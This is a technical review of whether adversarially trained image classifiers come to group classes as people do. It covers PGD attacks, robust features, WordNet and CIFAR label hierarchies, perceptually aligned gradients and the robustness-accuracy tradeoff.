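# Whether adversarially trained image classifiers learn human semantic categories: the evidence from label hierarchies

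## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. Researchers developed it for security. Since 2018, many have also held that, as a side effect, the network comes to use patterns that people would recognise and arranges its classes roughly as people do, with cats near dogs and both far from trucks. If they are right, a purely defensive technique moves machine vision towards human categories without anyone specifying those categories.

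*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early version of the argument. People do not react to tiny changes in pixel values, so a network that withstands such changes shares an invariance with people and may also rely on what they rely on. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared adversarial training to building a network with convolutional layers, which make it less sensitive to an object's position in the picture. In both cases, the designer picks something that should not matter and restricts what the network can learn. The first evidence was visual, mostly pictures made from the gradients of robust networks.

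The argument is suggestive, but a classifier that shares one invariance with people could still differ from them in many other ways. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, treated the resemblance as still unconfirmed, while noting that much research already relied on it.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Take an image x that a network correctly assigns to class c. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, an adversarial example is a second image z that meets these conditions:

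$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d$$

Here g_k(z) is the network's score for class k, so the first condition means the top-scoring class is now wrong. The second keeps z within distance ε of the original image, where ε is the perturbation budget. The third keeps every pixel value in the valid range.

Standard training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

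$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches the allowed set S for the alteration δ that most increases the network's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The label doesn't change, so an altered image of a cat is still labelled "cat".

This formula does not relate one class to another. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so the loss for a cat picture is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "dog" or "truck". If a robust network puts cats near dogs, that arrangement must come from the images and from the way the network learns.

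Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Their settings for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. With this budget, the attack may move a pixel value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. It starts at a random point in that range, say 125, and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising the value would raise or lower the loss. If raising it would raise the loss, the value goes up by 2, to 127. If the gradient has the same sign at the next step, the value reaches 129, which is over the limit, and the projection Π puts it back to 128. All the other values in the image move at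 the same time, each according to the sign of its own gradient. After seven steps, the training algorithm updates the weights to reduce the loss on the finished image with its original label. The attack then starts again against the updated network.

In 2017 the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy against that attack). The same architecture reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with standard training, and this gap complicates most of the comparisons this subject depends on.

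### What "robust" leaves out: the budget and the test

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l-infinity budget lets an attack change every value a little. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 budget lets an attack concentrate the change in one part of the image. For l2 attacks, PGD steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation back to length ε.

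*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists the usual budgets for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1: 8/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An l2 budget of 0.5 lets each value change by only about 2.3/255 if the change is spread evenly, but it lets a single value change by half its full range if the others stay the same.

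Two "robust" networks may therefore have learned to withstand different perturbations. The budget also matters to the argument from human perception, which works only if the perturbation makes no difference to people's judgement of the image. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, show an image of a ship attacked with an l2 budget between 1.5 and 2.0, in which the perturbation has added a visible wheel. The network classified the image as "automobile", which is an understandable error given the wheel.

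Testing the claim also requires checking that a network is robust. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often overestimates a defence's robustness. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. They therefore built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size (one of them using a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled), another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. In 2020 they ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Nearly all were less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then made AutoAttack the standard test for its public leaderboard. A network that resists PGD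 only because its gradients are obscured has not learned the invariance, so its categories are not evidence for or against the claim.

### Robust and non-robust features

The most influential account of what adversarial training changes inside a network came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

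$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second for every γ of zero or more. If "furriness" separates cats from trucks with a correlation of 0.6, and an attacker can lower that only to 0.4, furriness is robust. If a faint texture has a correlation of 0.3, and the attacker can lower it to −0.5, the texture is useful on ordinary photographs but indicates the wrong class under attack.

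Ilyas and colleagues found, surprisingly, that such features exist in real data. They took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when images from each true class always got the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and the original training set gave 95.3%. In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Standard training on those images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack.

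The definitions of robust and non-robust features specify a norm and a perturbation budget but do not refer to people, so they do not guarantee that adversarially trained networks learn human categories. That is a hypothesis, based on the reasoning that standard networks use both kinds of features, people cannot see the non-robust ones, and adversarial training discourages the network from using them, so the remaining features should be meaningful to people. But a robust feature need not define a category. A large blue background is a robust clue for "airplane", since no small perturbation can remove the sky, but nobody thinks blueness makes something an airplane. Even a network that used only recognisable features, such as whiskers and wheels, might not place cats closer to dogs than to trucks. Abreu and colleagues described the expectation that robust networks should be more semantic, but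 reported the opposite from their own experiments.

Later papers have also challenged the account of adversarial examples as non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues granted in 2019 that some adversarial examples might not involve such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights, and distinguishes them from the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had already questioned the account by applying its definitions to other kinds of training, such as self-supervised learning, where the network learns without labels. To the extent that adversarial training patches blind spots rather than replacing one set of features with another, there is less reason to expect it to make a network's features more human.

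### The datasets and their label hierarchies

To test whether a network groups classes as people do, researchers need a record of how people group them. They take this record from the labels of a few standard datasets.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, six of them animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). It has no hierarchy, though the split into animals and vehicles is obvious. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, and each image has a fine label, such as "maple", and a coarse label, such as "trees". There are 20 of these superclasses with five classes each. Some include classes that don't fit, as Krizhevsky acknowledges in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Mushrooms, for example, are grouped with fruit and vegetables. The vehicle superclasses are a bigger problem for this report. "Vehicles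 1" includes bus and train, while "vehicles 2" includes streetcar, lawn-mower and rocket, so a network that mistakes a streetcar for a rocket stays within the superclass, but one that mistakes it for a bus does not.

ImageNet is much larger, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images in its most used version. The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets called synsets and links each set to a more general one, such as "chair" to "furniture". None of the 1,000 classes is an ancestor of another, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The selection is lopsided. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that only three of the classes are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. WordNet records relations between the meanings of words, not whether people see a resemblance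 between the things those words name.

Two measures turn such a tree into numbers. Path similarity is 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of links on the shortest path between two classes, the formula given in the documentation of Wn, a software library for WordNet. The other measure is the height of the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both classes. Take a small tree in which "thing" divides into "animal" (cat, dog) and "vehicle" (truck, ship):

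| Pair | Links | Path similarity | Lowest common ancestor | Its height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 0 | 1 | cat | 0 |
| cat, dog | 2 | 1/3 | animal | 1 |
| truck, ship | 2 | 1/3 | vehicle | 1 |
| cat, truck | 4 | 1/5 | thing | 2 |

NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows that dog and cat score 0.2 in the real WordNet, where their lowest common ancestor is "carnivore". Cat and truck get the same score in the small tree because it has fewer levels, so scores from different trees are not comparable.

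Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, graded wrong answers by the height of the lowest common ancestor and found that mistake severity on ImageNet had hardly changed over years in which the number of mistakes fell sharply. Abreu and colleagues used average path similarity and the share of mistakes that stay inside the right superclass. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) showed that averages taken over mistakes can improve when a network gets worse. If a network makes five mistakes at height 1 and five at height 2, the average height is 1.5. Ten additional mistakes at height 1 would lower it to 1.25. Adversarial training usually adds mistakes on unaltered images, so it could improve the average in this way.

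The test also needs a comparison with a standard network. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that the confusions of ordinary ImageNet classifiers already followed the WordNet grouping, even though their training had not used it. Because cats and dogs look alike, a robust network that confuses them is evidence for the claim only if it does so more than its standard counterpart.

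### Three meanings of "aligned"

Papers on this subject often call robust networks "aligned" with people, and they mean at least three things by it.

Perceptual alignment concerns what a network's gradients look like. To check it, researchers compute how the score for "cat" changes with each pixel, or repeatedly alter an image to raise that score, and see whether the result looks like parts of a cat or like noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, coined the term "perceptually-aligned gradients". They also found such gradients with randomized smoothing, another way to make classifiers robust, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an image. For some years researchers judged alignment by eye. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured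 it by comparing a classifier's gradients with those of a model that generates images.

Semantic organisation concerns distances between classes. Engstrom and colleagues measure the distance between two images as the l2 distance between their activations in the network's last hidden layer. Averaging those activations over each class gives a distance between classes such as "cat" and "truck", and one can check whether these distances correlate with distances in WordNet or in the CIFAR-100 grouping. Mistake severity provides indirect evidence about semantic organisation.

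Measuring behavioural alignment requires data from people. In an odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and pick the one that does not belong, and their choice is compared with the network's. Error consistency, one of the measures used in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), measures whether a network and people err on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would produce. If both are right 90% of the time, they would be both right or both wrong on 82% of images by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the score is 0.5.

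A network can have one of these properties without the others. Standard ImageNet classifiers confuse classes along WordNet lines, yet following their gradients generally produces grainy pictures, so some semantic organisation exists without perceptual alignment. Srinivas and colleagues attribute perceptual alignment to a network being less sensitive to changes that make images unrealistic than to changes that keep them realistic. This explanation would hold even if cats, dogs and trucks were all equally far apart, so it does not require semantic organisation. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, showed that training a network directly for recognisable gradients makes it more robust, which strengthens the evidence linking gradients to robustness but does not involve the class tree. In behaviour, a network might keep its mistakes within the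 right superclass as often as people do, yet make them on entirely different pictures. People asked for the odd one out may also go by colour or shape and group an orange with a basketball, although WordNet does not group them.

A high score on one kind of human likeness is a poor guide to scores on other kinds. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared measures of resemblance to human and animal vision, taken from brain recordings and behaviour. Across 80 models and 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.198. In a smaller set of 42 models, agreement with people about which parts of an image matter did not correlate significantly with any other measure. The study did not include distances in a label hierarchy, so it leaves open how closely semantic organisation tracks the other measures.

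## Gradients and reconstructed images from networks trained on nine merged ImageNet classes

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues published the first evidence that adversarially trained networks rely on recognisable patterns. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of a test image and displayed it as a picture, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. They did this for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

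A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so Tsipras and colleagues also made large changes to test images. They used PGD to maximise the loss within a budget far larger than the training budget. On the reduced ImageNet, the l2 budget was 1 in training and 40 in this test. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 40 is about 26 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. With a standard network, the result looked like the original photograph with noise on top. With a robust network, the image took on features of another class and could often pass for an example of it. Blending the original image into the final one gave a fairly plausible series of pictures in between. They described these experiments as "only exploratory".

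### Reconstruction, blending and single features

In 2019 Engstrom and colleagues turned from the loss to the last hidden layer. The activations there form a list of numbers, the representation R(x), from which the final layer computes the class scores. Their main test, representation inversion, works backwards from those numbers to an image:

1. Choose a target image x₂, say a photograph of a dog, and record its representation R(x₂).
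2. Choose a starting image x₁, which can be an unrelated photograph or random noise.
3. Change the pixels of x₁ by gradient descent until its representation is as close as possible to that of the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The search ran for 10,000 steps, with a limit on δ too loose to matter much. If the representation records what people see in a picture, matching it should make the starting image look like the dog. With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the starting image, although its representation was almost the same as the dog's. With a robust network, the result resembled the target in its main features, whichever image the search started from.

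A robust network is trained to resist small changes to an image, so small changes should not be enough to make its representation match that of a different image. Engstrom and colleagues therefore varied the limit on how far the starting image could move and plotted how close its representation came to the target's. The standard network's representation came close with little movement. The robust network's match stayed poor until the limit was much larger than the limit of 3 used in training, so training against small perturbations had also changed its response to large ones. This is one of the few results in the founding papers that does not depend on someone's subjective judgment of an image.

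Inversion also gives a way to move one image towards another. Engstrom and colleagues took the representations of two photographs, mixed them in some proportion λ, and searched for an image whose representation matched the mixture:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \lVert \lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda)R(x_2) - R(x)\rVert_2$$

With a robust network, raising λ in steps produced a gradual, believable change from one object to the other. Averaging the pixels of the two photographs gives a double exposure, with both objects faintly visible. The standard network did about as badly as pixel averaging. The search started from the averaged pixels, and with the standard network it barely changed them.

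Engstrom and colleagues next tested individual numbers in the representation by changing an image to make one number as large as possible. In the robust network, the same number tended to produce the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most strongly also contained that pattern. The standard network produced images that looked meaningless or hardly different from the starting images. Earlier researchers had obtained better pictures from standard networks by adding rules that favour natural-looking images, but those rules make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. The robust networks needed no such rules. Engstrom and colleagues could also add a single feature, such as stripes, to a photograph and leave the rest mostly intact by stopping the search as soon as the chosen number exceeded all the others.

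### Restricted ImageNet and its nine animals

Most of these ImageNet pictures came from networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, a smaller dataset that Tsipras and colleagues built by keeping some of the usual 1,000 classes and merging similar ones into superclasses. They mention eight superclasses in their text but list nine in their table. The class ranges in the table add up to 203 original classes: 118 of dogs, 21 of birds, 20 of insects, 18 of primates, nine of fish, five each of cats and turtles, four of crabs and three of frogs.

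The reason was practical. ImageNet is a difficult problem even for standard training, and the PGD steps before every update multiply the computation. The accuracies that Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 for one architecture, ResNet-50, show how much easier the merged problem was:

| Labels | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (l2, ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 superclasses | standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
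| 9 superclasses | adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| 1,000 classes | standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 classes | adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Merging the classes weakens the evidence for semantic organisation. The labels already group a Chihuahua with a Saint Bernard, so robustness need not be the reason the network treats them alike. All nine superclasses are animals, so the dataset cannot show whether cats end up closer to dogs than to trucks. The superclasses also differ in size. If every original class contributes the same number of images, a network that always predicts "dog" is right 58% of the time.

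The merged labels cannot explain why the robust and standard networks differ, though, because the standard networks learned from the same nine labels and still failed the tests. The basic effect also appears without merged classes. Engstrom and colleagues repeated inversion and the single-feature test with networks trained on all 1,000 classes and got what they called nearly identical results, even though the robust network now misclassified more than 40% of unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues had found recognisable gradients on CIFAR-10, where cat and dog are separate classes. Later in 2019, Kaur and colleagues used randomized smoothing on the full ImageNet and produced recognisable images of classes as specific as "solar dish", although the solar dish image contained several overlapping dishes. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura,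 2022) reports the effect in networks that label every pixel with one of 21 classes.

Perceptual alignment therefore also occurs in networks trained with fine labels. Engstrom and colleagues showed blending between two images and the addition of single features only on Restricted ImageNet. The early experiments also did not isolate the effect of the labels, which would require comparing two robust networks trained on the same photographs, one with nine labels and the other with 203.

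Engstrom and colleagues took the robust network trained on the nine animal superclasses and inverted its representations of images from other ImageNet classes and of structured random patterns. The reconstructions still resembled the originals, which they took as a sign that the network had learned general features. That seems fair, but a network trained only to sort animals has no category for these images, so it must be preserving visual content such as outlines and colours. A representation can preserve that content and still order the classes in a way no person would, so this result also makes inversion look less like a test of categories.

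### From looking at pictures to measuring them

In their 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argued that claims about the human alignment of robust networks rested mostly on visualisations. They knew of no formal validation, and said it would have to come from psychophysics, the controlled study of what people perceive. Researchers have since shown people images generated from such networks. The review also warned that robustness can go too far, since a network trained to give the same label after any change of a given l2 size must do so even when the change plainly alters what the picture shows.

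*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) had already called human inspection of gradients potentially very subjective and proposed measuring instead how accurately a classifier could recognise the class from the gradient picture alone. This measurement shows whether the gradient carries information about the class, but not whether a person could see it. A year later, the mislabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can classify images by patterns that people cannot see.

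In 2022 Ganz and colleagues still judged alignment by eye and wrote that no metric existed. Alignment is hard to measure partly because no single gradient is correct. Changing a dog's ears, muzzle or fur can make it look more like a cat, and a gradient that points towards any of these changes would look sensible.

Gradients can also be misleading. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. A simple way is to add the same function of the image to every class score. This changes the gradient of each score but not the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. The loss gradients in the 2018 pictures would stay the same because the loss depends on the probabilities, but pictures made from the gradient of a single class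 score would change. Noisy score gradients are therefore weak evidence that a standard network relies on meaningless patterns.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran the most demanding recent test in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and followed the gradient of one class until the network was more than 90% confident in it. They repeated this many times for each class in 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. In almost all cases the result still looked like noise, including for all ten classes of an adversarially trained network with 43% robust accuracy. For a network with 60% robust accuracy, only dog and horse were recognisable among the samples they display. For one with 71%, deer was recognisable as well.

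They also measured how varied the images were that a network confidently assigned to one class. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of those images along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 50 if the images vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies in one direction. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently classifies as that class, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so these images vary in almost every possible direction. For the most robust networks, it was about 250. The recognisable samples came from the classes with the lowest ratios, such as deer, at 80 in the network with 71% robust accuracy.

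The starting points help explain why these results seem to conflict with the striking pictures of 2018 and 2019. Tsipras and colleagues started from photographs. Kaur and colleagues started their images of solar dishes and other classes from noise fitted to photographs of the target class, so the seed already had some of its colours and layout. Engstrom and colleagues succeeded from plain noise, but they matched the whole representation of a real photograph, which gives the search much more guidance than a single class score does. The standard networks had the same help and still failed, so the difference between standard and robust networks is real. But the early pictures made what the robust networks had learned about a class look more complete than it was. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where samples from the more robust networks showed textures, patches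 of colour and parts of objects.

Researchers still rely on the idea that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow perceptually meaningful directions. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distance between images for this reason.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues gave the most developed explanation in 2023 of why training against tiny perturbations should make gradients recognisable. They start from the fact that very few of the possible arrangements of pixel values look like photographs. One can picture those that do as a thin, curved surface, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of all arrangements. A small step along the surface from a photograph of a dog gives another plausible photograph, perhaps with the head turned slightly, while a step off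 the surface adds something like noise.

Let f be the network's score for one class, u a small random perturbation, and u_off the part of it that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues compare how much each changes the score:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho$$

A network with a small ρ is off-manifold robust, since little of its sensitivity comes from unrealistic changes. For very small perturbations, the change in the score is the product of the gradient and the perturbation. The average square of that product is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and for off-manifold perturbations only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts. The ratio therefore becomes

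$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_x^{\text{off}} f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2}$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the manifold runs along the first axis, and the gradient is (3, 1). The off-manifold share is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. When a network's share is low, its gradient lies nearly along the manifold, so following it changes a photograph into something that still resembles a photograph.

The theorem is close to a restatement, because "insensitive in these directions" and "small gradient in these directions" mean the same thing for tiny changes. The explanation depends on two further steps, neither of which Srinivas and colleagues fully prove for real networks.

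First, robust training has to reduce off-manifold sensitivity more than on-manifold sensitivity, although it penalises all directions alike. They argue that this happens because the classification loss opposes the penalty in only some directions. To tell cats from dogs, a network must respond to the changes that turn one into the other, and those lie along the manifold. Responding to changes off the manifold doesn't help it classify the training data, so it can lose that sensitivity without classifying the data any worse. They show this exactly for linear models and rely on experiments for other models.

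The second step is about why such gradients look meaningful, and here Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into signal and distractor. In a photograph of a bird, the signal is the part that carries information about the label, ideally the bird, and the distractor is the rest. They consider an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class for every image. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\,|\,x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,y) - \sum_j p(j\,|\,x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,j)$$

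The background contributes the same amount to the first term as to every term in the sum. Since the probabilities p(j|x) add up to one, the two contributions cancel, and the gradient is zero on the background. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it is confined to the signal.

To test the account, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, a gradient-norm penalty, randomized smoothing and a related smoothness penalty, each at many strengths. The gradient-norm penalty adds λ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² to the loss and involves no attack. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. They treated a direction as on-manifold if changing those numbers could move an image in that direction.

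To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each gradient with the score from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images step by step. The score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. They measured the similarity between gradient and score with LPIPS, which is based on the activations of an older classifier, AlexNet. Other researchers had shown that LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of similarity.

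As the strength of robust training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate, but more sensitive to changes off the manifold than on it, and its gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and the similarity between its gradients and the diffusion model's score reaches its peak.
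- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls too. The network stops responding to differences between the classes, its accuracy drops steeply, and its gradients become less recognisable again.

The gradient-norm penalty and randomized smoothing followed the same course as adversarial training, so the effect does not require training on adversarial examples. Measurements in the excessive regime also support the warning from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that more robustness does not always bring a network closer to people. Two robust networks trained with different perturbation budgets may be on opposite sides of the peak.

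Since alignment in this account depends on a ratio, a network could have recognisable gradients and still be easy to attack, and there is some evidence that this happens. Sandoval-Segura describes a 2020 study by Aggarwal and colleagues in which training against a weak attack produced recognisable gradients but little or no robustness. Ganz and colleagues trained for recognisable gradients directly and got substantial robustness. Adding their gradient loss to adversarial training raised robustness by up to 2.24% against the attacks used in training and 5.25% against unfamiliar ones. Recognisable gradients and robustness usually occur together, but neither guarantees a particular amount of the other.

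The measure only partly addresses the 2020 objection. It replaces a researcher's impression with a number, but nobody asked people to rate the gradients, and the diffusion model is a substitute for an ideal classifier that does not exist.

### Whether the account needs semantic categories

In this account, anything that carries information about the label counts as signal, even if people wouldn't consider it part of the object, such as the blue sky behind airplanes. Srinivas and colleagues concede that in datasets with many varied classes, the background may always carry information about the class, which leaves no distractor to ignore. For ImageNet, the account therefore explains why gradients look like parts of photographs better than why they should look like parts of the right object. Their cleanest evidence for the second point comes from an artificial dataset in which each picture contains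 a handwritten digit and an irrelevant letter "A". A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably.

Although the account needs labels to define the signal, its measure of alignment works without them. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients for all ten classes and compared the total with a diffusion model trained on images alone. The results were qualitatively the same as with a diffusion model trained with class labels. Much of what the measure detects may therefore be resemblance to natural images in general.

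Face recognition provides a further check because each class is a different person, so all the classes belong to one everyday category. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. Gradients can evidently be recognisable even when the network has no grouping like animals and vehicles to learn.

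If the account is right, coarse labels should affect what the gradients show. Coat markings help a network separate 118 kinds of dog. Once all the dogs share one label, markings that only distinguish breeds no longer help predict it, so the gradient should fade there while remaining strong on whatever separates dogs from cats and birds. Both sets of gradients could look natural to a person, who would find it hard to tell by eye which network had learned the finer categories.

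## The loss of accuracy under adversarial training and how it distorts comparisons

The robust networks that produce recognisable gradients also misclassify more unaltered photographs than standard networks. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with several l-infinity budgets. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.2% with standard training to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into the training batches raised the 8/255 figure to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

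### A task in which high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues argued that this loss may be unavoidable, and built an artificial task in which it provably is. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

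The first feature is strong because its sign matches the label 95% of the time if p = 0.95, and a small perturbation cannot turn +1 into −1. Each of the other features is weak, a random number from a bell curve centred slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

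An attacker can now change every feature by up to 0.06. For an example labelled +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves its centre from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature drops at most from 1 to 0.94.

The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If 0.5 ≤ p < 1 and the l-infinity budget ε is at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

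$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To prove this, let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature matches the label, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature does not. The classifier's clean error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ.

The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. An attacked +1 example with a matching strong feature therefore looks just like an unaltered −1 example with a mismatched one. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets the attacked example right only when it would get the unaltered one wrong, which happens at rate B. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a mismatched strong feature right at rate A. Its accuracy under this attack is

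$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B + pA\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where the first step uses p ≥ 1 − p.

With p = 0.95 and 1% clean error, the bound on robust accuracy is 19 × 1%, or 19%. A classifier reaches it by making all its mistakes on the 5% of examples whose strong feature doesn't match the label. If it gets a fifth of those wrong, its clean error is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% and its robust accuracy is 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. Allowing 4% clean error raises the bound to 76%, and allowing 5% raises it to 95%, which is the robust accuracy of a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

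More training data cannot help, because the limit comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this task sets the weight of every weak feature to zero. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, the adversarially trained one similarly ignored all pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the budget.

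### Replies from class separation and from more data

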